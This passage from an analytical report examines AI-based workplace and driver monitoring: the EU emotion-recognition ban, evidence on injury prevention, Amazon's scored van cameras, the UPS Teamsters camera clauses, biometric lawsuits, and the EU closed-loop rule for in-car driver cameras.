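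In this case, the best documented of its kind, Amazon used the scanners to run its warehouses and assess its staff, and cited safety as one of several reasons for collecting the data. The scanners were therefore not a safety device that became a disciplinary one. The case shows how hard those purposes are to separate once a single record serves all of them. It also shows how slow the remedy is, since the final ruling came six years after the inspections. Ordinary cameras may get quicker attention. The CNIL sanctioned 16 organisations over video surveillance of employees in 2025, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures*.

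### Emotion recognition and the safety exception

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except those intended for medical or safety reasons, rather than leaving proportionality to be judged case by case. The ban took effect in February 2025, and companies that breach it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

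A broad safety exception could defeat the ban, since an employer can present almost any interest in workers' moods as concern for their safety. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 therefore interpret the exception narrowly. "Safety" covers protecting life and health, but not protecting property from theft or fraud. The exception also doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work or systems for detecting burnout or depression among staff. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, so judges may eventually interpret the exception differently.

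The Act's preamble treats fatigue and pain as physical states rather than emotions, so a system that detects only drowsiness needs no exception. The distinction is sensible because a drowsy crane operator is an immediate danger, while a bored one usually isn't. But a vendor might use readings from the same headband to estimate both drowsiness and stress. A software update that added a stress score could turn a lawful device into a banned one, so an employer would need to know what each update changed.

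The ban is also limited to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heart rate. A union official told the Victorian inquiry about a financial adviser whose employer used AI to rate recorded conversations. The adviser had said that it had "unfortunately" been rainy, and the software marked the whole conversation as negative because of that word. The adviser went through a disciplinary process before anyone established that nothing was wrong. Even in the EU, the ban would probably not apply to software that judged only the words.

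There are good reasons to treat emotion differently from posture or distance. A safety manager can check a forklift's distance with a tape measure but has no similar way to check whether someone is angry. Farthing and colleagues describe one emotion recognition system that rated Black faces as angrier than white ones even when both were smiling. They also cite research suggesting that emotion monitoring itself causes stress, which would work against the purpose of a wellbeing product.

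### Does the monitoring prevent injuries?

Employers have a serious case for collecting plenty of data, because they have a duty to protect their workers and cannot fix a hazard they don't know about. Workers may not report near-misses, but a camera can record each one. A month of recordings might show that most near-misses happen at one blind corner, where a mirror or barrier would solve the problem. Researchers told GAO about wearables that detect chemicals and extreme heat around oil and gas workers, and others that alert assembly workers to rest when their heart rate is too high. Other interviewees said that people who work alone in remote places may feel less anxious if the company will know when they need help.

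GAO's review appears to give this case good support. Of the 122 studies, 36 dealt with physical health and safety. GAO counted 13 that found monitoring can alert workers to problems and 13 that found it can reduce the risk of injury, with some studies in both groups. Four found that it increased the risk.

The titles of the 13 studies on reducing injuries suggest that many tested whether a device worked, not whether fewer people got hurt. Two are about radio tags and their antennas, one is a pilot study of ballet dancers, and several are about predicting fatigue in construction workers. GAO gives the example of wristband sensors that can identify unsafe behaviour on building sites, but the study behind it is a self-described "feasibility verification". Such tests are necessary, but accurate detection prevents injuries only if somebody then changes the work.

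The evidence of harm is thin as well. GAO lists four studies that found a higher risk of injury, but it also lists two of them among the 13 that found a lower risk. The other two concern taxi and ride-hailing drivers and New York delivery workers, whose jobs differ a lot from factory work. GAO acknowledges that many of the studies it reviewed rely on self-reports, and that few used clinical measures or followed workers over time.

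An employer with one site would struggle to tell from its own figures whether cameras prevent injuries. Suppose a warehouse with 500 workers has 20 injuries in a normal year, and new cameras prevent a fifth of them, so the expected number falls to 16. If injuries occur independently, chance alone typically moves a yearly total of 20 up or down by about 4.5 (the square root of 20), so a fall to 16 could easily be luck. A vendor's before-and-after comparison from one site is therefore weak evidence. A company with 50 warehouses could learn much more by installing the system at 25 of them, chosen at random, and comparing injuries over the next year or two. It would also have to check that workers at the monitored sites weren't reporting fewer of their injuries.

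Some evidence suggests that repurposing safety monitoring could undo its benefit. Seven of GAO's interviewees said that monitoring productivity can push people to work faster and raise the risk of injury, and GAO had reported a similar link in earlier work. If a posture camera also counts lifts per hour, workers have a reason to hurry through the lifts it is meant to make safer. They may also leave a fatigue watch in a locker if they could lose a shift because of its readings. In the Australian poll, 68% of workers found monitoring acceptable for health and safety, but only 44% for tracking productivity. An employer that uses the same monitoring for both could lose the cooperation it needs for safety.

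### Blurring faces, reporting by group and consulting workers

Blurring faces is an obvious safeguard for camera systems, since a safety officer can study a dangerous lift without knowing who made it. It protects people from casual curiosity, but much less from a determined manager, who can match the clip's time and workstation to the rota, or look up the original CCTV recording if it remains on another server. Blurring therefore works best when the system deletes the original quickly or somebody outside the management line controls access to it.

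Group reports usually provide more protection, because a manager who receives only weekly totals for a loading bay cannot open one worker's record. They suit many safety tasks, such as finding the blind corner. But the groups have to be big enough. If only two people work in the bay on each shift, a manager can infer a lot about both of them from the shift's total. The CNIL's weekly statistics for each worker are a weaker form of aggregation, because they hide individual pauses but still let a manager rank the workers.

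Some hazards do require individual data. A worker with an irregular heartbeat needs to know about it, and the device can alert the worker directly. Someone who repeatedly lifts badly may need training, and an employer could give the information to a trainer who has no say over pay or discipline. Fatigue predictions are different, at least for software like Readi, which works largely from the shift schedule. If it predicts that a worker will be exhausted on Thursday, the sensible response is to change Thursday's shift. Fatigue Science nevertheless advertises that its software can show whether risk is "concentrated among a few workers".

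Technical protections also need someone with the power to keep them in place. In much of Europe, employees can elect a works council to represent them. Works councils are especially strong under German law, because an employer needs their agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. The courts look at what a device can do, so calling it a safety system does not avoid the requirement. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The resulting agreement can cover all five choices, for instance by banning the use of posture data in disciplinary cases and requiring deletion after a week.

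This gives works councils a stronger position than San Diego's privacy board, whose objections the city council could overrule. But many smaller firms have no works council, and where one exists, its members may lack the expertise to notice that an update has added a new score. It is easier to establish what such agreements permit than how far they reduce misuse or injuries.

Consultation is rarer where the law does not require it. In a 2024 survey of Victorian union members cited by Farthing and colleagues, 81% said their employer had not discussed its surveillance with them, and 1% had a chance to opt out. People who answer a union's survey may be unusually dissatisfied, but 81% is a large majority. GAO found six studies linking a lack of transparency to worse mental health, so explaining a system properly may help workers even when they cannot veto it.

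The Victorian committee recommended that employers give 14 days' written notice of surveillance, state its purpose, and consult workers before introducing or changing it. It also wanted a person to review any automated decision that could significantly affect a worker, and an independent regulator to investigate complaints. The committee concluded that disclosure and consultation would not be a significant burden. The Victorian government supported 15 of the committee's 18 recommendations in principle and kept the other three under review. A 2025 bill in New South Wales instead treated excessive monitoring as a health and safety risk that employers would have to consider.

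The US federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In October 2024 the Department of Labor published advice on AI monitoring that recommended human oversight, openness about what employers collect, and a way for workers to correct data used in important decisions. By the end of January 2025 the department had removed the advice from its website. Because the advice was voluntary, its removal did not change employers' legal obligations, but workers lost an official standard they could cite.

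## Cameras facing delivery and lorry drivers

Drivers spend most of the working day in one seat, so a single camera can film nearly all of it. Amazon began fitting AI cameras in its American delivery vans in early 2021, and what they detect affects how much its contractors earn. UPS uses a similar device, but its union contract bars the company from recording drivers.

Amazon's van drivers work for small firms called delivery service partners, not for Amazon. These firms run Amazon-branded vans under Amazon's rules. In 2021 about 2,000 of them employed 115,000 drivers, according to Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021), which also describes the scoring system in detail. The cameras were still in use in November 2026, according to Rosenblum's *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (2026).

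### How an AI cab camera works

Amazon's cameras come from Netradyne, whose Driver•i device sits on the windscreen. One lens faces the road, one faces the driver and two face sideways. Netradyne (2026) advertises that its software analyses all driving time, not only the seconds around a sudden jolt.

Software of this kind estimates where a driver is looking by finding points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. Their arrangement shows which way the head is turned, and the position of the pupils can refine the estimate. If the driver looks away from the road for longer than a set time, the software records a distraction. It estimates drowsiness from the gap between the eyelids. An object detector checks for a phone in the hand or at the ear, and for a seat belt across the chest.

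These are only indirect signs of danger. A driver checking a side mirror before changing lanes turns their head much as one looking at a shop window does.

The road-facing camera picks up missed stop signs, red lights and tailgating. For tailgating, the software estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead and divides it by the van's speed:

Following time = distance to the vehicle ahead / speed

An internal Amazon document that Vice obtained set the minimum following time at 0.6 seconds. At 50 km/h, a van breaks this limit when it is within about 8 metres of the vehicle ahead. If another car cuts in 7 metres ahead, the following time drops to about 0.5 seconds, which breaks the limit even though the van driver has done nothing wrong.

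When the device detects an event, a recorded voice may tell the driver to "maintain safe distance". The cameras record all the time but upload footage for only 16 kinds of action, according to the BBC's *Amazon faces spying claims over AI cameras in vans*. The footage goes to a website that both Amazon and the delivery firm can open. A former driver writes in Jacobin's *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (2026) that drivers now receive their clips too.

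### What Amazon said the cameras were for

Amazon's launch material for the cameras described uses beyond safety. In a 2021 video, a safety manager said the company could use footage to investigate thefts and accidents, Context reported. The accompanying privacy policy allowed Amazon to use footage in employment decisions, according to GeekWire. In 2023, however, an Amazon spokesperson told Fortune that the cameras help keep drivers and communities safe, and that claims they are "intended for anything else are incorrect".

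A manager who dismissed a driver over a clip would therefore be following the written policy but going beyond the purpose Amazon gave to the press. That makes the cameras an awkward case of function creep. In March 2021, senators including Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren asked Amazon whether it would use the recordings to evaluate drivers' performance, according to S&P Global. By that autumn, data from the cameras counted towards a weekly score.

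Amazon is also extending the monitoring beyond the van by introducing camera glasses that switch on when the driver parks and show delivery instructions in the driver's field of vision. Jacobin concedes that the glasses will very likely make deliveries safer, because drivers can watch where they are going instead of looking at a phone. But the glasses also photograph customers' homes, and customers cannot opt out (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out*). Amazon told reporters that "the intent has never been stuff like surveillance". Intent is a weak safeguard, because Amazon gave a similar assurance about the van cameras while its policy allowed other uses.

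### From an event to a lost bonus

In 2021 Amazon rated each driver every week from "fantastic" to "poor", and combined the drivers' results into a scorecard for their firm. Safety and compliance made up 40% of the firm's score, covering seat belts, speeding, road signs, distraction and following distance, plus a driving score from a phone app called Mentor.

A firm with a "fantastic" score typically had no more than five following-distance events per 100 trips, and had to have fewer than five distractions. Amazon allowed 50 sign and signal violations per 100 trips, but counted running a red light as ten. At five following-distance events per 100 trips, a firm that sends out 30 vans six days a week, or 180 trips, could have only nine a week among all its drivers. One driver cut off by other cars twice a day would reach ten in a five-day week.

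The scores mattered because pay depended on them. One owner told Vice that Amazon paid an extra 15 cents per package to firms rated "fantastic", which comes to $3,000 a week for a firm delivering 20,000 packages. A small firm may need that money for repairs and wages. Another owner texted drivers that the firm had lost "several thousands of dollars" because of someone's seat belt, and that anyone with a single Netradyne event would lose their incentive pay.

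Amazon therefore set the thresholds and the bonus, while the delivery firm decided the consequences of an event for the driver. This split makes responsibility hard to assign, because Amazon could say that it never docked a driver's pay and the firm could say that it had no control over the score. Amazon may have changed the figures since 2021.

The evidence on dismissals is weaker. Drivers told Vice about lost bonuses, lost prizes and angry phone calls. *UPS using AI surveillance cameras from Lytx to monitor drivers* (2025), an article on the socialist news site WSWS, asserts that firms such as Amazon have used footage to justify firings, but it names no case. WSWS is hostile to both the companies and the union leadership.

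### False alerts and appeals

Vice mainly interviewed six drivers in five states and the owner of a delivery firm in Washington State. They said the camera recorded events when drivers looked in a mirror, adjusted the radio or were cut off by other cars. A driver in Oklahoma said most false alerts concerned stop signs. The camera mistook yield signs for stop signs, and a few times it flagged a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. It also penalised drivers who stopped just past a sign because a bush blocked their view. Fortune reported that the camera recorded a driver as being on the phone when he was scratching his beard.

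Some drivers changed how they drove to get better scores from the cameras. Several told Vice that they stopped twice at junctions, once so the camera would register the stop and again where they could see the traffic. Futurism reported that one driver told researchers at the DAIR institute about pressure to brake hard at yellow lights regardless of the cars behind. Others covered the lenses with stickers. All these habits can improve a score without making anyone safer, and sudden braking may well cause crashes.

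These interviews show that false alerts happen, but not how often, because they cover only a handful of unhappy drivers. Amazon could find out quite cheaply by having outside reviewers watch several hundred randomly chosen clips and publishing the share that were false alerts. The driver in Fortune's article, who disliked the cameras, still reminded viewers that "it's just for safety".

Delivery firms could dispute an event through an automated portal. Amazon said its employees reviewed every appealed event by hand so that errors would not count against drivers or firms. Four drivers and the Washington owner said appeals were impossible in most circumstances. The owner thought appealing was futile because there were many events, reviewing them was a lot of work and the chance of success was low. A driver in Los Angeles said his firm had emailed Amazon to ask for the images behind his score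 and got no reply.

Both accounts could be true, because Amazon can review every appeal it receives even if most false alerts never reach it as appeals. The driver depended on an employer who had to spend staff time on the complaint, and Amazon then judged its own system. Sending drivers their clips should help them gather evidence, but it doesn't give them an independent person to show it to.

### Do the cameras prevent crashes?

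Amazon told Vice in 2021 that since it installed the cameras, accidents had fallen by 48% and distracted driving by 75%. In 2023 it told Fortune that collisions had fallen by 35%. Without a comparison group, these large reductions could partly reflect changes in routes, training or staff. Distractions and sign violations could also have fallen because drivers learned what sets off the camera. Amazon introduced the cameras to groups of delivery firms at different times, so it could have compared firms that had them with firms still waiting for them.

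*Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (Claims Journal, 2020) reports a widely quoted independent estimate that video monitoring could prevent between 20% and 52.2% of large-lorry crashes involving driver error. The upper end of this wide range is close to the 52% fall in risky driving, not crashes, that an earlier study found at one haulage company after supervisors began coaching drivers with video. That study had no control group and lasted four months.

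The best evidence on why monitoring works comes from a study by the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) followed 315 vehicles at 20 sites for about two years. The drivers delivered goods to convenience stores or serviced oil and gas sites. Every vehicle had one camera facing the road and another facing the driver.

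After a period with no individual feedback, the researchers divided the sites into three groups. The first got only a warning light, which flashed yellow or red after harsh braking or swerving. The second got the light and weekly coaching, in which a supervisor privately went through the driver's riskiest clips. These two groups then swapped treatments, while the third received neither. Throughout the study, the researchers randomly sampled one clip per vehicle per day, and reviewers at the vendor scored how risky the driving was.

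| Comparison | Relative change in the odds of seriously risky driving | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching and lights, against neither | 0.52 | 0.33 to 0.82 |
| Coaching and lights, against lights alone | 0.61 | 0.43 to 0.86 |
| Lights alone, against neither | 0.86 | 0.51 to 1.43 |
| After all feedback ended, against drivers who never had any | 0.27 | 0.12 to 0.60 |

A figure of 0.52 means that if the odds of risky driving fell to 80% of their starting level without feedback, they fell to about 42% with coaching (0.80 × 0.52). Coaching clearly helped, but the result for lights alone is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

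The study has important limits. It measured risky driving but not collisions, which the vendor did not score because of liability concerns. The company with the delivery lorries did not randomly assign its sites to groups. The lights reacted after harsh manoeuvres, whereas a modern device can warn a driver who is still looking at a phone. Such a warning might work much better, so the study is weak evidence against in-cab alerts in general.

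The study bears on whether managers need to see the clips. During the lights-only period, supervisors had agreed not to watch them, and the improvement was small and uncertain. When supervisors watched clips and talked to drivers, risky driving fell substantially. The researchers did not test whether drivers improved because of the advice or because they feared the boss. The coaching was meant to be supportive, and the benefit lasted after it ended. This suggests that drivers learned from it, unless they assumed someone was still watching.

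Even so, the study supports fairly narrow access. Someone has to see the worst clips, but nothing in the results suggests this person needs power over pay or dismissal. Coaches don't need old footage either. A Virginia Tech study found that coaching worked better within a week of an incident, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022). A fleet could therefore delete most clips after two or three weeks with little loss of safety.

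Linking pay to individual events has even less support, because it is uncertain how well they predict crashes. NIOSH still lists as an open question whether drivers who brake hard more often are more likely to crash. Amazon bases a bonus on collisions instead. Its freight service, Amazon Relay, says an opt-in scheme pays the independent haulage companies that carry its freight an extra 2 to 5 cents for each collision-free mile. A lorry that covers 100,000 miles a year without a collision would earn its company an extra $2,000 to $5,000. The company's cameras share only limited collision data with Amazon, which doesn't need to know what else the driver does in the cab. But crashes are rare and partly a matter of luck, so a small company could lose its bonus because of one unlucky crash.

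### What the UPS contract says

UPS began installing cameras made by Lytx in 2020. It first described the inward-facing part as a sensor that alerts the driver, according to FreightWaves' *UPS testing of telematics tools draws ire of union dissident group*. The same hardware can also record or livestream the cab, as the union reform group Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU) warned in *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras*.

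The Teamsters, who represent about 340,000 UPS workers, made the cameras an issue in their 2023 negotiations. Members ratified the resulting five-year contract that August, Louisville Public Media (2023) reported. The terms are in Article 6 of Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023):

| Device or data | What UPS may do | What UPS may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-facing camera | Nothing; it must disable any recording or monitoring function | Record video or sound in the cab |
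| Driver-facing sensor | Sound an alert for distracted driving; identify coaching needs during initial training or the 30-day probation | Use it at any stage of discipline, or as the only reason to reject a new driver |
| Forward-facing camera | Film the road | Use it for discipline |
| GPS and other vehicle tracking data | Use it for discipline alongside other evidence | Discipline anyone on this data alone, except for dishonesty |

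UPS's contract with the Teamsters bans discipline based "solely" on tracking data. If GPS shows a van parked for an hour and a supervisor then goes out and sees the driver asleep, UPS can use both the GPS data and what the supervisor saw. The union's own summary includes the word "solely" (Teamsters, 2023), but the union's president, Sean O'Brien, described the terms too broadly when he said that UPS cannot use data "from any type of technology" to discipline drivers (Solomon, FreightWaves).

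The exception for dishonesty is also a possible loophole. The contract defines dishonesty as an act or omission meant to defraud the company, and says that misremembering what the data show is not enough by itself. But arbitrators or grievance panels repeatedly upheld dismissals under similar wording in an earlier contract, according to *Technology & Discipline* by Teamsters for Democratic Union (TDU). In one case, UPS fired Ron Revels, a driver of 21 years, after his handheld device showed he had worked during time he had recorded as a lunch break. He had cut the break short to make deliveries on time, according to TDU's *Language Needed to Protect UPS Drivers from Spy Technology*.

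The contract also requires UPS to give the union 45 days' written notice of a significant technological change and to meet its representatives before going ahead, except in an emergency. Unresolved disputes go to a panel with equal numbers from each side, and deadlocked cases can go to binding arbitration. Amazon's contractors have no comparable place to take a dispute. However, the rule covers only changes "in equipment or materials" that significantly affect working conditions, and UPS could argue that a software update is neither.

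### Grievances under the UPS contract

Drivers soon disputed whether the sensor was a camera. UPS told a local union that it had disabled inward-facing video and audio, and that from September 2023 the sensor gave only audible alerts and managers could see no data from it in Lytx's online portal. That is close to the closed loop that EU rules require in new cars. But a UPS driver, Wayne Adkins, took several devices apart and found that the inward-facing and road-facing parts used the same type of image sensor. He filed a grievance, according to WSWS, which doesn't report the outcome.

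Adkins is right about the hardware, since the device has to capture images to detect where someone is looking. Whether the contract allows the device is less clear, because it says that "vehicles may not be equipped with inward-facing cameras" but then allows sensors that can only work the way a camera does. Read as a whole, the contract probably permits a device that analyses images and discards them, but drivers who had heard that the union stopped the cameras had reason to feel misled.

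A more serious complaint is that some managers have called experienced drivers into the office over distraction alerts. Teamsters for a Democratic Union's *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors* calls this a clear violation and urges drivers to file grievances. It also says Lytx has confirmed that the devices don't record audio or video. If UPS had turned off the alert data everywhere, managers would have had no obvious way of knowing about the alerts. Some sites may have had different settings, or managers may have learned of the alerts another way. The union can demand evidence that UPS has disabled a camera, but an independent check of what the device transmits would be stronger evidence than a letter from the company.

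No arbitration ruling on the UPS camera terms appears to be public. In a case against the Californian utility PG&E, an arbitrator barred the company from using vehicle tracking or swipe-card data to support any discipline, according to the decision published by the union IBEW Local 1245. The ban also covered behaviour discovered even partly through that data, though PG&E could still act on misconduct it had discovered entirely by other means. This is stricter than the ban on relying "solely" on data, because a manager cannot use tracking to find a suspect and then collect other evidence.

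The UPS terms may reduce safety, because experienced drivers get the alert but no coaching from clips, and the evidence is better for coaching than for alerts. The same contract lets union members train other drivers, forbids those trainers to discipline anyone, and bars UPS from using their training records as grounds for discipline. One compromise would be to let these trainers, but not managers, see a driver's riskiest clips. Drivers might then get most of the benefit of coaching without the threat of discipline. Airline pilots' unions have agreed to something similar for flight data.

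Collective bargaining can protect drivers only where they have a union. DHL accepted a ban on recording in the cab in a separate agreement covering 3,500 Teamsters, Teamsters for a Democratic Union reported. But Amazon's delivery firms are almost all non-union, and Amazon has stopped working with firms whose workers tried to organise, according to the Shift Project (2025), a Harvard research group. The UPS terms also expire in July 2028, when the company can try to negotiate their removal.

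### Biometric privacy lawsuits

Drivers without a union have sometimes gone to court instead. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of people's face geometry, and lets individuals sue. Lorry drivers there accused Lytx of scanning their faces to identify what they were doing at the wheel. WSWS reported that Lytx denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $4.25 million to settle a class action involving 3,600 drivers. That is about $1,180 per driver before legal fees.

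The case ended in a settlement, so the court did not decide whether detecting a phone or a yawn counts as scanning face geometry. The question also matters for closed-loop devices, because the drivers' complaint was about analysing faces, and turning off the recording might not have resolved it.

State laws on biometrics, recording and notice differ, and fleets need to pay particular attention to notification and consent, according to *Fleets, cameras, and AI* (Scirica, 2026). Amazon's drivers already have to sign a form consenting to the use of their biometric data. The form may protect the companies from a lawsuit like the one against Lytx, but it gives little protection to a driver who needs the job. Consent rules also don't limit what an employer does with lawfully collected footage, so a driver could win compensation for an unauthorised face scan and still lose a bonus because the camera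 detected a stop sign that didn't exist.

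## Driver monitoring cameras in new European cars

Since 7 July 2026, every new car sold in the EU has needed a system that follows the driver's gaze and warns them when they look away from the road for too long. In practice, carmakers do this with a camera pointed at the driver's face, as in Amazon's delivery vans. European law requires the car to process the images on board and delete them immediately, and it bars third parties from ever getting them. This is a stricter limit on secondary use than any city or employer in the earlier cases accepted, but the approval tests for new cars do little to check that carmakers follow it.

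The limit comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), a vehicle safety law that requires separate warnings for drowsiness and distraction. The European Commission, which sets the technical details, estimates that fatigue plays a part in 10–25% of EU road crashes, and its *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems* attributes 10–30% of European crashes to distraction. These ranges are wide, but even the lower figures would justify a cheap warning that worked.

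### What the two systems must do

Carmakers can provide a drowsiness warning without using a camera. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires the system to detect sleepiness from how the person drives, for example from fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones. Carmakers may add physiological measures. The system switches on above 70 km/h and must warn drivers by the time they reach level 8 on a nine-point scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake".

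Carmakers test the drowsiness detector on at least ten people. An average sensitivity just above 40% is enough to pass, so an approved system can miss nearly six in ten drowsy episodes. The Commission justified this low threshold by saying the technology was immature. The pass mark sets no limit on false alarms, although carmakers have a general duty to minimise errors. Such a detector may still be useful for reminding drivers to take a break, but it would be a poor basis for disciplining anyone, which is a good reason to keep its output in the car.

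The distraction warning does depend on gaze. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) divide the driver's view into three areas:

- Area 1 is the roof and anything in the car more than 55 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead.
- Area 2 is the windscreen and windows, with a margin of 10 degrees around them.
- Area 3 is whatever remains more than 30 degrees below eye level, such as the driver's lap.

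The system has to warn drivers only when they look at Area 3, though a carmaker may extend that area into the other two. The time limit for looking there is 6 seconds at speeds from 20 km/h and drops to 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h. Carmakers can add up to 1.5 seconds for difficult conditions that they have declared in advance.

Distance travelled before the warning = speed × time limit

In 3.5 seconds, a car covers about 49 metres at 50 km/h and 126 metres at 130 km/h. At 49 km/h, the longer limit of about 6 seconds still applies, so the car can cover 82 metres.

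The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and it may intensify until the driver looks up. Depending on the carmaker, drivers can switch off either the warning or the whole system, but it comes back on every time they restart the car.

The road safety group ETSC (2023) told the Commission that the draft rules were too weak for such a serious problem. Some drivers instead find the systems too strict. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitaler Aufpasser*, a German news agency report from July 2026, describes cars that beep when the driver glances at the landscape or looks back at the children. The default areas don't require a warning for either glance, so these alarms probably come from detection errors or from stricter settings that the carmaker chose. The rules also let carmakers add their own triggers, including signs of "cognitive distraction". Carmakers are therefore fairly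 free to choose what the system detects, and the strict limits apply to what happens afterwards.

### The data rule, clause by clause

Article 6(3) of the 2019 regulation sets four limits on data from both warning systems.

| Limit | What it prevents | Where the wording is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The system may continuously record and keep only the data it needs for its purpose | An archive of footage in case it proves useful | The technical rules let the distraction system adapt to a driver's earlier behaviour, which requires some memory |
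| Processing takes place within a closed loop | Uploading images or alerts to a server | The article does not define "closed loop" |
| Third parties may not have access at any time | Sales to insurers, reports to employers, police requests | The carmaker may not count as a third party |
| The system deletes the data immediately after processing | Searches through old recordings | The article sets no maximum in seconds |

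The third limit, the ban on third-party access, has the most important gap. In general EU data protection law, a company that decides how and why to process personal data is not a third party, so a carmaker could argue that the ban does not apply to it. But the closed loop and immediate deletion should still keep the images off its servers, and the Ostfriesen-Zeitung article describes transmission to the manufacturer, insurers or authorities as illegal.

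The technical rules also forbid the distraction system to identify anyone. It may use camera images to measure gaze and register, for example, that someone looked down for four seconds, but it may not use biometric data that could single out a person. The drowsiness system must work without facial recognition in normal operation.

### Why deletion is stronger than a list of forbidden uses

Washington State's plate reader law and the UPS contract both restrict what people may do with data they already have, so somebody has to notice a breach and prove it. Deleting the data removes most of that work, as it did with ShotSpotter's older audio, and means legislators don't have to predict every future use.

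The closed loop also keeps the images outside the Data Act, an EU law that gives people and companies a right to the data their connected products generate and lets them pass it to a business of their choice. The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) includes raw camera images among the data this right can cover, but excludes data that the car processes on board and deletes immediately, so that even the manufacturer cannot retrieve it. Without this exclusion, an insurer might offer a discount to drivers who requested their gaze data and handed it over, and a fleet operator that owned its cars might request the data itself. The guidance does not bind the courts, but its reasoning on this point seems sound.

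However, the same signal can exist inside and outside the loop. A drowsiness system can infer sleepiness from steering, and the Commission's guidance lists steering wheel angle among the raw data that users may be able to request. If a carmaker's server already receives that signal for another purpose, an insurer with the driver's permission could in principle use it to calculate its own sleepiness score. Article 6(3) protects the warning system's data, but it doesn't stop others from inferring sleepiness from data held outside that system.

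### What the approval tests check

Before selling a new model, a carmaker needs type approval, in which a national authority and a testing organisation confirm that the model meets the rules. To test the distraction warning, a driver stares at a series of spots, such as the lap, glove box, gear lever and touchscreen, at both 20–35 km/h and 50–65 km/h. The model fails if the system gives no warning for the same spot in the first test and two retests. The test driver has no glasses, hat or beard unless the carmaker chooses to allow them, so the test may reveal little about how well the system works for people who do.

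The annexes describe no comparable test of where the data go, although the testing organisation must ensure that the system meets all the technical criteria, including the closed loop. The carmaker's documents must explain the system's inputs, triggers and warnings, but the list of required contents doesn't include what the system stores or transmits. The testing organisation isn't even allowed to pass the list of secondary inputs on to the authority, presumably to protect trade secrets.

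A basic test would be feasible. An inspector could set off warnings while recording the data the car sends out, then examine the system's memory. The data is likely to be encrypted, so the carmaker would probably have to help, but carmakers already have to supply confidential documents for other parts of the approval.

Even a thorough test would cover only the software installed that day. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires the carmaker to assess whether an update affects an approved system and to go back to the authority if it does, so the company making the change is the first to judge it. Inspectors at periodic roadworthiness tests may also be able to check the warning system's "software integrity" electronically, where the vehicle allows it and the necessary data are available. That check could reveal tampering, but an official update that quietly let data out of the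 closed loop would presumably pass.

### Adding a second function to the same camera

Article 6(3) covers the two warning systems but not the camera itself. A carmaker could also use the camera for video calls, or to recognise the driver and adjust the seat. Those functions come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a specified purpose, a legal basis and notice to the people recorded, but not a closed loop.

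The EU's privacy regulators have added little on this point. In February 2025, Moritz Körner, a member of the European Parliament, asked them about cameras in cars. The chair of the European Data Protection Board replied that organisations should assess their role and the risks and follow the GDPR's general principles (Talus, 2025, *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment*). The letter mentions the distraction rules only in a footnote, as an example of a machine helping a human to decide, and does not interpret the closed loop.

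The strict deletion rule in Article 6(3) could also stop applying when a driver turns on driver assistance with a button on the steering wheel, even though the same camera is still pointed at the same driver. When a car steers and brakes under the driver's supervision, the distraction system is allowed to switch itself off if the assistance system has suitable driver monitoring of its own. Article 6(3) doesn't name that monitoring, or the systems that Article 11 requires in automated cars to check that the driver is available to take over. The GDPR and any additions in the technical rules for those systems govern the data from both.

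An employer that wants clips can also fit its own camera next to the built-in one. The closed loop does not cover this second camera, but the GDPR and national employment law would apply, and in Germany the works council would have to agree.

### Has anyone enforced the closed loop?

Germany's federal data protection authority considers the legal rule itself adequate. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung article, its spokesperson said that state data protection authorities can check compliance and act on serious breaches. The federal vehicle authority can also spot-check models and order recalls. A recall is a serious threat to a carmaker, perhaps more so than a modest fine, but it can be ordered only after someone finds the fault.

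Two American journalists were more doubtful. Reason's *European cars are spying on their drivers* (2026) found it unclear how anyone would enforce the rule, and Ismail (2026), in *In-Car Cameras Are Now Required in Europe. US Isn’t Far Behind*, observed that requiring a closed loop is very different from enforcing one. Neither these articles nor the German report mentions an audit, a complaint or a fine. That is weak evidence of compliance, because all three appeared within about two months of the rule applying to every new car. However, new models have needed the system since July 2024, according to Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU law, so regulators have had cars to examine for over two years.

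### American carmakers and the sale of driving scores

In 2024 a New York Times investigation found that General Motors (GM), Honda and others had shared data on US customers' driving with data brokers. Ismail recounts that some brokers sold the data to insurers, which used it to raise customers' premiums. A driver could pay more for insurance because of a feature that seemed to offer only feedback on their driving.

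The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused GM of collecting and selling driving and location data without drivers' informed consent. Under a settlement announced in January 2025, GM may not give such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. The ban is a real penalty, but it came after the sales, applies to one company and will expire. A working closed loop would have prevented the sales by leaving GM with no data to sell.

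The comparison makes Europe look somewhat better than it should, because the American scores came from behaviour such as hard braking, not from cameras watching drivers' eyes. Article 6(3) would not have covered those data either. A European carmaker that sold them would be accountable under the GDPR, like any other company.

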